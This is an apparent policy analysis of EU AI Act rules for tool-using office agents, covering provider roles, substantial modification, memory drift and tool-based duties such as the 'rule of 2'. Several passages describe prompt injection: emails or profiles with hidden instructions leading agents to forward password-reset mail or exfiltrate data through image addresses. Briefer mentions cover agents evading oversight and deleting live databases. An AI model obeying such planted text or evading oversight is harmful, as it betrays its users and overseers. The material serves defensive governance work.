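Paragraph 12 and point (c) can be read together. If the company sells the assistant for any purpose, that includes ranking applicants, and the company is the provider of a high-risk system. If it consistently excludes recruitment, the assistant is not high-risk when sold, and a customer who uses it for recruitment may be changing the assistant's purpose. On this reading, the Commission and BSA disagree about only one of the following cases.

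| What the software company sells the assistant for | Provider under the Commission's draft | Provider according to BSA |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants | Software company | Software company |
| All office work, with no exclusions | Software company | Accountancy firm |
| All office work except recruitment and other listed uses, in all materials | Accountancy firm, if the request changes the purpose | Accountancy firm |
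| Summarising supplier mail only | Accountancy firm, if the request changes the purpose | Accountancy firm |

Each case in the table has only one provider, which partly answers BSA's complaint that the draft splits responsibility between two companies. The complaint is stronger for linked agents from several suppliers.

It is unclear when the condition in the last two rows is met. One request might be enough to change a system's purpose, or the firm might have to use the assistant for recruitment regularly or set it up for that. ACT wants the Commission to give examples and to make sure that ordinary configuration, fine-tuning (further training of a model on a customer's own data) or use in a particular setting does not unexpectedly turn a customer into a provider. The industry is divided over who should be responsible. BSA would make the customer responsible for every high-risk use of a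 general-purpose system, while ACT wants duties to fall on whoever actually controls the risk. CADE reports that CDT Europe also asks when a deployer takes on a provider's responsibilities, because general-purpose models may become high-risk in use even if the original provider did not intend it.

An accountancy firm would struggle to meet a provider's duties, and most firms in its position would probably not notice that they had become providers. It would have to complete a conformity assessment before putting the assistant into service for recruitment, which in practice means before the manager sends the request. It would also have to document a model that it did not build and cannot inspect. Under Article 25(2), as adopted in 2024, the original provider must give a new provider information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk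 one. By excluding recruitment, the software company may therefore shift the duties to its customer and avoid having to help with them.

The software company is better placed to do most of the technical work. It can test how the assistant ranks applicants of different sexes or ages, build in logs and change the product if the results are bad. It also profits from advertising the assistant for everything, and under paragraph 12 it is responsible for that choice. But it cannot know which jobs its customers will fill or how closely a manager will check the list. Gardhouse and colleagues pointed out that the Act assumes clearly separate roles for provider and deployer. With a general assistant, the software company and its customer each have only part of the knowledge and control that a provider needs.

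### Guidelines still missing

The Commission has been aware of this problem since at least the summer of 2025, when its consultation, reproduced in AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk*, asked how intended purpose applies to general-purpose AI systems. *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission's AI Office told EU countries that September that one set of guidance would cover the high-risk categories and another would cover the obligations of the different companies in the supply chain.

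That separation suits most products, but not general-purpose agents, because the same exclusion can determine both the agent's class and who its provider is. The European Commission promises in a footnote to paragraph 14 that separate guidelines on Article 25 will explain in more detail when each of the three cases applies. Respondents to the 2026 consultation therefore had to comment on paragraph 12 without knowing when a customer would become the provider instead.

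The classification guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, but the consultation on the draft did not close until 23 July. The European Commission's September overview of the Act listed neither final classification guidelines nor guidelines on Article 25, and there was no sign of either by late November. For now, a company with a general assistant can best protect itself by excluding each of the listed uses by name and removing every advertisement that contradicts those exclusions. This protects the applicants much less, since a manager can still ask the assistant to rank them.

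## When an agent gains tools after it has been assessed

A provider classifies an agent before selling it, but a customer may connect new tools to it a week later. The AI Act handles later changes through "substantial modification", a concept from older EU product law. The concept suits tools that people add deliberately, but it is harder to apply when an agent's behaviour shifts without anyone altering the agent. It also does not cover agents outside the high-risk class, whatever tools they gain.

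### What counts as a substantial modification

Nannini and colleagues regard the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) as the source of the central regulatory tension for agents. To qualify, a change must come after the system has gone on the market or into service, and the provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy, logging and human oversight, or alter the system's intended purpose.

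CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, gives an example with both effects. A retailer buys a high-risk system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department later also uses the system to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' video recordings. Promotion is a separate listed use, so the purpose has changed, and the new data and video analysis may change the system's accuracy and risks. Smaller changes are harder to judge. If the department only adjusts the scoring weights in the vendor's settings and lowers the shortlist cut-off, the code and training data stay the same, but different people get interviews.

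According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment even if the current customer keeps using it. Under paragraph 4, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* page describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes.

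The Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, contains a separate test for software. The Guide is not binding, but Nannini and colleagues note that the authorities that police the market rely on it heavily. A software change turns a product into a new one under three conditions:

1. The change modifies the product's original functions, type or performance, and the initial risk assessment did not anticipate this.
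2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
3. Someone makes the modified product available on the market or puts it into service.

White & Case's *Revised EU "Blue Guide" on product rules zooms in on e-commerce* explains that all three conditions must hold and that authorities judge them case by case. The AI Act is stricter. Under Article 3(23), a change of purpose can be enough even if the risk is no greater. Article 43(4) makes the third condition largely irrelevant, because a modified system needs a new assessment even if it stays with the same customer.

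A new assessment may be less work than it sounds. The provider of a recruitment agent assesses its own product, and CERRE points out that under the Blue Guide the provider need not repeat tests on anything the modification doesn't affect.

The July 2026 amendment did not change Articles 3(23) and 43(4). According to its *Article 96* page, the European Commission must still issue guidelines on substantial modification, and it was preparing them in June 2026. The amendment did clarify the exemption for systems already on the market. According to recital 39 of the text from the Council of the EU (2026), one unit lawfully sold before the rules start is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. The recital gives no examples of the significant design changes that end the exemption, so it is unclear whether adding a tool counts as one. A provider might therefore launch an agent with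 a long list of tools before the rules start, in case adding them later would end the exemption.

### Listed tools and new tools

Configuration C of the office assistant is the easiest case for testing the rules. It is high-risk because it ranks job applicants. Suppose its provider assessed it when it had access to a mailbox, the applicant records and a calendar.

| Event | Example | Substantial modification? |
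|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool from the documented list | C checks the calendar to see when the manager needs the ranking | No |
| Connecting a new tool server | The employer connects a service that searches applicants' social media | Probably |
| Building up memory across sessions | C notes that the manager rejects people with gaps in their CVs and starts ranking them lower | Yes, unless the provider planned and assessed such changes |
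| Combining permitted tools in an unforeseen way | C finds in the calendar that an applicant moved an interview because of a hospital appointment, and ranks that person lower | Unclear |

Checking the calendar is part of the system the provider assessed. Nannini and colleagues say the same of any tool the agent chooses from a documented catalogue, provided that the provider foresaw, tested and documented such choices and assessed their risks.

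A provider could try to avoid later assessments by listing every tool a customer might want. CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment, which determines who has to reassess what later. But a provider with a long list has to show that the agent complies with all the listed tools connected. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, not counting longer sequences or the order of the calls. A provider that listed a tool without testing it would also have little evidence to show an authority.

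A documented tool can also change while keeping its name. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses this estimate to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's provider then recalibrates the estimates on newer patients in a planned update. The update is probably not a substantial modification, but it may make the alarms less reliable even though the second system hasn't changed. C would face the same problem if the supplier of the applicant database started filling gaps in the records with its own guesses.

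The second event involves a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents in a standard format so that a customer can connect them without rewriting the agent. The provider of C did not foresee a social media search. The search adds information about applicants that can alter the ranking, so the provider's tests for accuracy and bias no longer describe the system in use. CERRE cites gaining the ability to use external tools and operate more autonomously as an example of a change that may affect compliance. Adding the search also seems to meet the first two conditions of the Blue Guide.

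A new tool can also affect security. A recital of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products (reproduced by Springlex, 2024), gives the example of a feature update that adds a new input element to an application and so gives attackers more ways to attack it. Adding a social media search to C has the same effect, because an applicant could hide instructions to the agent in a public profile. But a server that only converts time zones would hardly affect compliance, so somebody has to examine each new tool. If the employer connects one that substantially modifies C, the employer becomes the provider.

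### Agents that find their own tools

An agent could also search a public directory of tool servers during a task and connect to one itself. Article 3(23) is not limited to changes that people make, so this connection could be a substantial modification too. The new assessment would presumably have to come before anyone used the modified agent, but the agent may have finished the task by the time it is assessed.

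Stating in the documentation that the agent can connect to whatever server it needs probably would not help the provider. The allowance in Article 43(4) covers changes that the provider determined in advance, and nobody can assess a tool without knowing what it is. It is also doubtful that connecting a tool counts as learning.

Article 25(4) is another obstacle. In the amended version from the Council of the EU, it requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies tools used in it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. If an agent picks a commercial server in the middle of a task, there would normally be no such agreement with the supplier. Tools publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt. For commercial tools, the rule in effect pushes providers of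 high-risk agents towards a closed list of suppliers.

Legal writers have only begun to deal with such agents. CERRE considers a general assistant that gains tool use and planning, then contributes to a high-risk purpose that no one deployed it for. CERRE finds the rule on changed purposes poorly suited to this case because the purpose emerges from the agent's own behaviour. It wants the Commission to clarify how the operator and the provider should share responsibility.

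### Memory and unforeseen combinations

When C builds up memory, its store of notes grows but the model is not retrained. The allowance for learning can still apply, because the description in Recital 128 is broad enough to include an agent that adapts its work to its notes. The provider could therefore decide in advance what C may remember, test the effects and document the limits. For example, C might be allowed to store the manager's preferred layout for the list but no judgements about applicants. The note about gaps in CVs, which could disadvantage parents who took time off, would then be outside the assessed limits.

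The Blue Guide is less helpful here because, as Nannini and colleagues point out, its test was written for firmware updates and software patches, which happen at a definite time. An agent's memory changes a little with each session, so there is no single update to compare with the original product. They call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework. They also find it unclear whether a product has been "made available" again if the same installation merely starts to behave differently. That question matters little under the AI Act, because Article 43(4) also covers a system that stays with its current user.

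In the last example, C has gained neither a tool nor a permission. One could argue that the system has not changed, because it could have used the hospital appointment against the applicant on its first day. On this view, the original assessment missed a risk, and the provider must correct the fault under its continuing risk management and monitoring duties. However, Article 43(4) refers to changes to a learning system "and its performance", which suggests that a lasting change in behaviour can count as a modification even if the software is the same. The first interpretation seems better for a single odd ranking, and the second for a pattern of behaviour that C has developed through its memory. The provider must act in either case, so the applicant's protection depends more on whether someone notices the problem than on which interpretation applies.

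### The claim that drifting agents cannot comply

In their guide of April 2026, Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change in an agent's behaviour:

- **Anticipated adaptation** includes choosing documented tools, retrieving documents and using information from earlier in the same session. It is not a substantial modification if the provider assessed it.
- **Continuous learning** changes the model itself, for example through further training on users' conversations. It may be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not cover it.
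- **Emergent drift** includes new patterns of tool use, shifts caused by memory across sessions, and strategies for evading oversight. The provider did not plan these changes and may not notice them.

The paper concludes that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents on the EU market if the agents' behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced. A provider must show that its agent meets the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and must monitor the agent after sale. The paper argues that the provider can do this only if it can tell whether the agent still behaves as it did in the assessment.

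The duties in this argument come from the Act, but Nannini and colleagues are wrong to present the conclusion as current law. The high-risk rules did not apply in April 2026 and still do not. The amendment that postponed them took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

It is reasonable to infer a duty to detect drift from those duties, but this is an interpretation. Article 14 requires appropriate and proportionate oversight, and does not expressly require a provider to detect every deviation. In a footnote, Nannini and colleagues go further and claim that a provider can comply only with infrastructure that sends every proposed action to a suitable level of oversight and records the responsible person's decision and reasons. The Act does not prescribe such infrastructure, though it may be a good way to build an agent. For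 a narrow agent, a provider might instead limit what the agent can do and have a person check every result.

Whether drift is untraceable is an engineering question, and the evidence is mixed. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath of systems made up of several language-model agents. Rath could measure the systems' decline in performance, but it followed irregular paths that current monitoring is not designed to detect. This is better evidence that drift is hard to trace than that it is impossible to trace. Nannini and colleagues also argue that researchers have hardly any validated methods for evaluating agents, because tools respond inconsistently and results are difficult to reproduce. But they make this point mainly about systems with several agents, so it applies less to C, which does one narrow job.

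The conclusion is almost true by definition because it covers only "untraceable" drift. A provider that cannot tell that its recruitment agent has started to treat applicants differently can hardly claim to be monitoring it properly. The argument does not establish how many agents drift untraceably, or whether a provider could make their drift traceable with ordinary engineering.

### A closed tool list with versioned records

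As a remedy, Nannini and colleagues propose that the provider regularly save a version of the agent's tool list, memory and operating rules, compare the agent's behaviour with the original assessment, and set thresholds at which an automatic alert leads to a reassessment. The provider would also have a written procedure for deciding whether a change meets the definition in Article 3(23).

C's provider could keep 200 invented job applications and have the agent rank them again with each saved version of its memory. It would need to run each test several times, because a language model may give different answers to the same input. If applicants with gaps in their CVs consistently ranked lower with a later version, the provider could find the note that caused this and restore an earlier version of the memory. A closed tool list, enforced outside the model, would stop C from connecting to an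 unknown server.

This deals with new tools and much of the drift caused by memory, provided that the records also cover the version of each tool and the underlying model. CERRE mentions a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. A record of only tools and memory would not show why. If the laboratory has withdrawn the old model, the provider can no longer repeat the earlier tests.

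The remedy is weakest against unforeseen combinations of permitted tools. A log may show that C opened the calendar before ranking the applicants, but not that the hospital appointment affected the result. The 200 test applications would reveal this only if somebody had thought to include such an appointment. Attackers can exploit the same weakness. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey by Kim and colleagues, which describes how false entries in an agent's memory can change its behaviour only under specific conditions, so ordinary tests may miss them.

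Data protection law limits what the provider can keep. In guidance from February 2026, the Spanish data protection authority recommended separating an agent's memory by user and by activity, setting strict retention periods and making erasure possible. Nannini and colleagues think that these demands and the AI Act lead to the same design, with limited, auditable and erasable memory. But the two can also conflict. If an applicant has a right to erasure, the provider may have to remove the applicant's data from every saved version of the memory, and then it can no longer replay exactly what C did. It could keep test results without personal data, but these would be less useful for explaining one applicant's ranking.

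Slow drift also raises the question of when many small changes add up to a substantial one. CERRE suggests that the Commission could require periodic checks of their cumulative effect while leaving routine updates outside the rules. It warns that a very broad definition of substantial change would discourage providers from improving their systems. Apple and Microsoft, which were among the companies that supported or contributed to CERRE's project, would benefit from a narrow definition. The warning is still sound, because a provider that expects a full reassessment after every correction may leave known faults unfixed. For agents with memory, periodic checks would work better than waiting for one large change, and the provider could compare saved versions.

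For an agent with one purpose and a short list of tools, these measures mostly resolve the objection that drift makes compliance impossible. They help much less if the agent can find new tools, because the provider has no fixed system to test.

### A payment tool without a new assessment

Suppose the software company adds a payment service to configuration B, the mail assistant, which turns it into configuration D. The agent's functions have changed and the risk of financial loss has increased, but the AI Act requires no new assessment.

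B was never high-risk, so its provider never had to carry out a conformity assessment against which the new tool could be compared. The European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that the rule on substantial modification covers systems that are already high-risk. The rule on changed purposes does not apply either, because paying invoices is not a listed use. CERRE sees a similar problem with general-purpose systems, which usually lack an assessed baseline, and asks for guidance on them.

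Adding a social media search may require the provider of C to assess the whole agent again, while B can gain access to a bank account in a routine update. This result is odd, but the rule on modifications does not cause it. D would not be high-risk even if the company sold it with the payment service from the start, and it would make little sense to demand an assessment only from companies that add the service later. Changing the definition in Article 3(23) would therefore not close the gap unless the law also set some duties for agents like D.

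The Cyber Resilience Act closes part of this gap. It covers software whether or not it is high-risk under the AI Act, and defines substantial modification in a similar way. According to CERRE, the factors in the Commission's draft guidance are whether an update introduces new threats, enables new kinds of attack, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. Connecting a payment service to an agent that reads strangers' emails could well qualify as a substantial modification, because a forged invoice could then lead directly to a payment.

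The Cyber Resilience Act's main product requirements apply from 11 December 2027. As Nannini and colleagues point out, the law may not cover an agent that a company offers purely as a web service. The general technical standards being developed for it do not address prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. The law also concerns only cybersecurity, so if D misreads a genuine invoice and pays €10,000 instead of €1,000, with no attacker involved, it does not require the company to prevent such mistakes.

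## Duties triggered by the tools an agent holds

A law could cover agents like configuration D by attaching duties to the payment service instead of classifying the whole assistant. Any agent that can spend money would then need, for example, a spending limit and a record of its payments, whether it worked for an accountancy firm or a florist. Tool-based duties make sense only if an agent's tools are a good guide to the harm it can do.

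### Evidence on tools and risk

Agents can increasingly change things as well as read them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 on public servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common standard for connecting tools to agents. A language model sorted them into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that change something outside the agent. Fourteen experts each classified 100 tools, and their answers matched the model's in 81% of cases.

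Action tools made up only 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% in 16 months, mainly because of tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Stein counts tools because they determine what a mistake or an attack can lead to. An agent that reads a malicious instruction on a web page can carry it out only if it has a tool for doing so. Agents have deleted live databases because they had tools that could modify them. However, the study did not measure harm or observe agents at work. A download shows that somebody installed a server, not that an agent called its tools, and many downloads may come from developers experimenting. Stein also had download figures for only about a fifth of the servers.

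Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring risk. The company had Claude score a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents, rating each from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval.

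Anthropic also grouped similar calls and averaged their risk scores. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4, autonomous cryptocurrency trading 2.2 and sending meeting reminders 1.7. A tool that only reads can therefore be riskier than one that spends money, so a law based only on whether a tool changes something would miss part of the risk. The scores are rough because Anthropic had to judge each call in isolation and could not tell whether the trades were real. It also believes that many of the riskiest calls were security tests, and its data cover only its own models.

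Outsiders have difficulty finding out what limits agents have. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent general-purpose agents, chosen for autonomy, influence and public availability. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in public sources and asked the developers for corrections, but did no testing. Twenty of the agents supported MCP. The researchers found documented limits on tool permissions for eight agents, and no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety.

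This is consistent with Anthropic's figure of 80%. Anthropic counted calls, so agents that make more calls count for more, while Staufer and colleagues counted products. A developer may also restrict an agent's tools without publishing the details.

The three studies support the claim that tools limit what an agent can do directly, but none of them links particular tools to recorded harm. The claim also doesn't cover harm that people cause by acting on an agent's text, as when a manager follows configuration C's unfair ranking of applicants.

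### From a list of tools to a duty

A tool-based law would first require a list of every tool and permission that the agent has. Someone would then record a few attributes of each, and the law would attach duties to these attributes or to combinations of them. For the office assistant, the record might look like this:

| Permission | Changes something? | Reversible? | Sensitive data? | Outside contact? | Spending limit |
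|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | No | Not applicable | Yes | Receives text from anyone | Not applicable |
| Send mail | Yes | No | Can pass it on | Writes to anyone | Not applicable |
| Open applicant records | No | Not applicable | Yes | Contains text written by applicants | Not applicable |
| Pay invoices | Yes | Often not | Yes, bank details | Pays anyone | €2,000 a day |

The law could require a log whenever an agent has permission to change something, and a spending limit whenever it has permission to spend money. Other duties would depend on combinations of permissions. Opening applicant records and sending mail are each fairly ordinary, but an agent that can do both can send the records to a stranger, so the law might require a list of permitted recipients.

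These duties would apply as soon as someone connected the tool. If the software company added the payment service to configuration B in a routine update, that configuration would need a spending limit from that day. Nobody would have to decide whether the update was a substantial modification. A florist whose agent could only read mail would have few duties, even if the provider advertised the agent for every kind of office work.

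Providers should already have much of the record. Nannini and colleagues consider a provider's most basic compliance task to be listing the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons, because different EU laws apply depending on what the agent does. A table of tools leaves out the affected persons, so it shows that C can open applicant records but not that applicants' chances of a job depend on the result.

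The choice of attributes is also open to debate. Stein suggests that future studies distinguish actions by how long their effects last, how serious they are and whether they can be reversed, and thinks these categories may have to differ between sectors. If so, a tool-based law would still need to consider the agent's sector.

### The rule of 2

The clearest existing rule about combinations of tools comes from computer security. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority, applies this "rule of 2" to agents that process personal data. Under the rule, an agent working without human supervision may have at most two of three properties:

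1. It processes information from uncontrolled sources, such as emails from strangers.
2. It can access sensitive information.
3. It can take actions automatically.

The name comes from a rule for people writing code for Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates that rule to 2019. According to Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, code should combine no more than two of these three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. A bug in code with all three could give an attacker extensive control over the computer.

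In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns against a similar combination, in which an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of an email as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. An attacker can therefore email the agent an instruction to forward the user's password-reset messages, which the agent may follow. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, reports that researchers got past all twelve published defences they tested. It is safer to assume that the model will follow some malicious instructions and to limit what it can do when that happens.

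Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) draws on both ideas. It widens the third property, communicating with outsiders, to include changing anything, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes files without sending them anywhere. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

The AEPD uses an agent that answers email automatically as its example. It regards the agent as unacceptable if it reads messages that may contain an attack, has unrestricted access to sensitive information and acts on its own. The guidance then describes what an organisation must restrict for each of the three permitted pairs. Configuration B, which agrees delivery dates with suppliers, could comply as follows:

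| Properties the agent keeps | What the organisation must restrict | Possible version of B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled input and sensitive information | Automatic actions without human supervision | B drafts replies and an employee sends them |
| Sensitive information and automatic actions | Information without guarantees of integrity and security | B reads only messages from verified suppliers |
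| Uncontrolled input and automatic actions | Access to sensitive information or personal data | B uses a separate mailbox without personal data |

The last version is hardly realistic, because even the names and email addresses of suppliers' employees are personal data. The version with verified suppliers is feasible but weaker than it looks, since an attacker may have taken over a supplier's mailbox. Drafting is therefore the only remaining option for most firms.

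The Spanish version is stricter than Meta's about long-term memory. Meta applies its limit within a session, a period of work that starts without text from earlier work. But an agent with long-term memory can carry a hidden instruction from one session into the next. The AEPD counts changing that memory as an automatic action, so an agent that reads strangers' mail and has access to sensitive information may not save notes unsupervised.

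Meta's version is stricter about payments because its second property includes access to sensitive systems as well as private data, whereas the AEPD's example mentions only sensitive information. An agent with access to a payment service but no confidential documents would clearly have Meta's second property, but arguably not the AEPD's.

The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum for cybersecurity. An organisation must also ensure, for example, that an agent works with accurate and unbiased information and uses no more personal data than it needs. The guidance is not law, but an organisation that ignored it would find it hard to argue that it had taken the appropriate security measures that data protection law requires.

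### The rule applied to the office assistant

Anyone can write to the mailbox, and it probably contains confidential correspondence. All four configurations therefore have the first two properties and differ only in the third.

| Configuration | Uncontrolled input | Sensitive information | Automatic actions | All three? | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reads mail | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
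| B: reads and sends mail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| C: also opens applicant records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D: also pays invoices, without the records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The AI Act separates C from the other three configurations, while the rule of 2 separates A from the others. The rule of 2 makes the better distinction for security. An attacker who hides an instruction in an email to A can at worst falsify a summary, but the same email sent to B could make B forward the firm's correspondence.

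Even A complies only under certain conditions. If it saves notes about suppliers in long-term memory, it has all three properties under the Spanish guidance. It may also be able to send data without a mail function. Willison points out that loading an image can be enough, because the image's web address can contain stolen information. If A's summaries can display images from the internet, a hidden instruction could use them to send confidential text to an attacker's server, even though A's list of tools would show only read access to a mailbox.

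For C, the rule helps protect applicants against a leak of their data but does little to protect them against an unfair decision. If the company removed C's permission to send mail and displayed the ranking on the manager's screen instead, C would have only two of the three properties, but it could still rank people lower for gaps in their CVs.

The rule also puts B and D in the same group, although D can lose far more money. Meta notes that the rule does not address agents' own mistakes. A payment limit of €2,000 a day would stop D from paying €10,000 after misreading an invoice, so a law for agents like D would need both the rule and limits on particular tools.

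The rule itself also has a flaw, which Willison noticed shortly after praising Meta's version. Posting on a forum as simonw (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, he objected that combining untrustworthy input with the ability to change something is not safe, even without private data. A mail agent with no confidential information could still confirm a false order in the firm's name. Willison conceded that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple. A law can be more complicated, so it could require supervision or narrow permissions for this pair too.

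### Leaving out the forbidden function

To stop A from sending mail, the software company can instruct the model never to send any or connect A to the mailbox through a read-only account. The instruction may fail if a malicious email causes the model to violate it, but with a read-only account the mail server would still refuse to send anything.

The second method follows the principle of least privilege, an old computer security rule that a program should get only the access it needs for its task. Developers can easily violate it by letting an agent use an employee's normal login. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system but does not establish which actions it is authorised to take. With the bookkeeper's login, D could probably change suppliers' bank details as well as pay invoices.

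A safer connection for D would accept payments only to account numbers on a list of suppliers, and only up to a daily limit. The connection would offer no way to edit the list or raise the limit. A payment to a new account number on a forged invoice would then fail even if the model treated the invoice as genuine. An employee would have to add each new supplier by hand, which is little extra work for this protection.

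Authorities could check such limits fairly easily. An inspector could use D's credentials to request a payment to an unlisted account and see whether the payment service refused. The inspector would not need to predict how a language model behaves in thousands of situations. Testing whether C ranks applicants fairly is much harder.

A law could also encourage least privilege. If it attached strict duties to unlimited payments and lighter ones to payments within a fixed list, the software company would have a reason to build the narrower tool. Excluding high-risk uses on paper gives the company no reason to change the product.

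The AI Act may eventually require least privilege for some agents. Nannini and colleagues infer from its cybersecurity requirements that technical standards for high-risk systems with tools will have to address privileges in the system's architecture, outside the language model. But these standards would apply to C and not to D, which needs such limits more.

Neither least privilege nor the rule of 2 replaces the other. B cannot agree delivery dates without permission to read and send mail, so least privilege alone would leave it with all three risky properties. Meta describes its rule as a supplement to least privilege.

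### Singapore's framework and the AI Act's rules on models

Singapore's official advice on agents starts with setting limits in advance. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026 and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, updated it on 20 May. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes it as the world's first framework specifically for agents that plan and act autonomously.

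Under the framework, organisations should begin by assessing and bounding the risks. They should also make people meaningfully accountable, introduce technical controls and help users act responsibly. A firm could bound the risk before its agent starts work by giving it read-only access to a mailbox, for example, or by setting a daily limit on its payment tool.

Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework covers every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including those that buy them from someone else. Including buyers makes sense for tools, because the buyer often decides which ones to connect. But the framework imposes no duty based on an agent's tools, since no authority could enforce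 it against a firm that gives its agent unlimited access to a bank account.

The AI Act already uses tools as a legal criterion, though only for general-purpose models. Point (e) of Annex XIII lets the European Commission consider a model's tool use when designating systemic risk. The provider of a designated model must manage the risks of the model's autonomous capabilities and of its use in agents, and a voluntary code of practice explains how. Gardhouse and colleagues find that this code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, while the Act itself contains relatively little about malicious misuse of agents.

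Annex XIII shows that the lawmakers saw a connection between tools and risk, but it would be a poor template for agents like D. The laboratory may have to consider in general that customers will connect its model to payment services, but it has no new duty when the software company connects a payment service to B. The criterion also matters mainly for smaller models, because the largest normally count as having systemic risk without it.

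### Coarse attributes and unreliable labels

Attributes describe what a tool can do, so they are bound to group harmless actions with serious ones. A tool that can send mail, for example, can send a thank-you note or a letter of dismissal. The choice of attribute also greatly affects how many tools a law covers. Judging by Stein's figures, a law covering every tool that can change something would apply to most of the tools that developers now download. A law based on irreversibility would have to cover every tool that can do something irreversible, however rarely an agent uses it that way. It may therefore be less selective than Anthropic's figure suggests, since the finding that fewer than one in a hundred were irreversible refers to actions rather than tools.

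Narrower permissions solve part of this problem. A tool that can only send delivery dates to three suppliers in a fixed format has a much clearer risk than one that can send any text to anyone. But narrowing permissions does not work for a personnel department's assistant that has to write both thank-you notes and letters of dismissal. To tell them apart, a person or a program has to read each message before it is sent.

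The labels may also be wrong. A tool's developer would usually describe it, and might wrongly call it "read-only" out of carelessness or to avoid duties. Meta suggests that each tool could come with a declaration of which of the three properties it involves, so that the agent's software could allow a call, refuse it or ask for approval. This would be useful between honest developers, but a malicious one could falsely declare a harmless combination.

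When six impartial experts checked whether the tools on a server worked in a narrow or an open-ended environment, Stein found that they agreed with the language model only 72% of the time. A law should use attributes that an inspector can test, such as whether a connection can delete a file, rather than broad descriptions such as "general-purpose".

An authority could not check every tool in advance. The number of public tools in Stein's data grew 36-fold in about a year, and 62% of the new servers in February 2026 showed signs that a coding agent had helped write them. But servers from registered companies such as PayPal and Google supplied about 5% of the tools and accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads, so an authority could check the most popular tools first and treat unchecked ones as if they had every risky attribute. For a tool that connects to a bank, it could also rely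 on the limits the bank enforces, whatever the developer wrote in the tool's description.

Labels for single tools must also account for tools that combine several functions. Willison describes a tool for GitHub, a website where developers share code, that could read public comments, open private projects and publish changes. An attacker could hide an instruction in a comment to make the agent publish private material. A rule that counted tools would have counted only one, even though that tool had all three properties of the lethal trifecta.

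### Browsers and code interpreters

Removing D's payment service would achieve little if D also had a web browser in which an employee had logged in to the firm's bank, because D could pay through the bank's website. D could also make payments with a code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes, if it had network access and the necessary passwords. An entry such as "browser" or "code interpreter" in a list of tools therefore reveals very little about what the agent can do.

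The most serious weakness of tool-based duties is their handling of general-purpose tools, which Stein concludes are harder to govern than narrow ones. A tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear use and a clear risk, whereas a browser can download either a file the user needs or malicious software. This weakness is growing, because although general-purpose tools made up only 14% of the tools Stein collected, their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%.

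A law could treat a general-purpose tool as having every attribute of the systems it can reach. A browser logged in to the user's bank would count as a payment tool, but the same browser without saved passwords would not. Meta uses this approach for a web research agent, which may visit any site and fill in forms but runs its browser in a sandbox (an isolated environment) without the user's existing logins. If an agent needs only a few websites, the software could also block all the others.

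This makes the duties depend on how the customer sets up the browser, so an inspector would have to examine the passwords and network connections as well as the list of tools. It would also put many coding agents under the strictest duties, because they run programs on internet-connected computers that hold confidential code. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. The strictest duties may be justified for an agent with access to a company's live systems, but they would be excessive for one that works on a copy in a sandbox.

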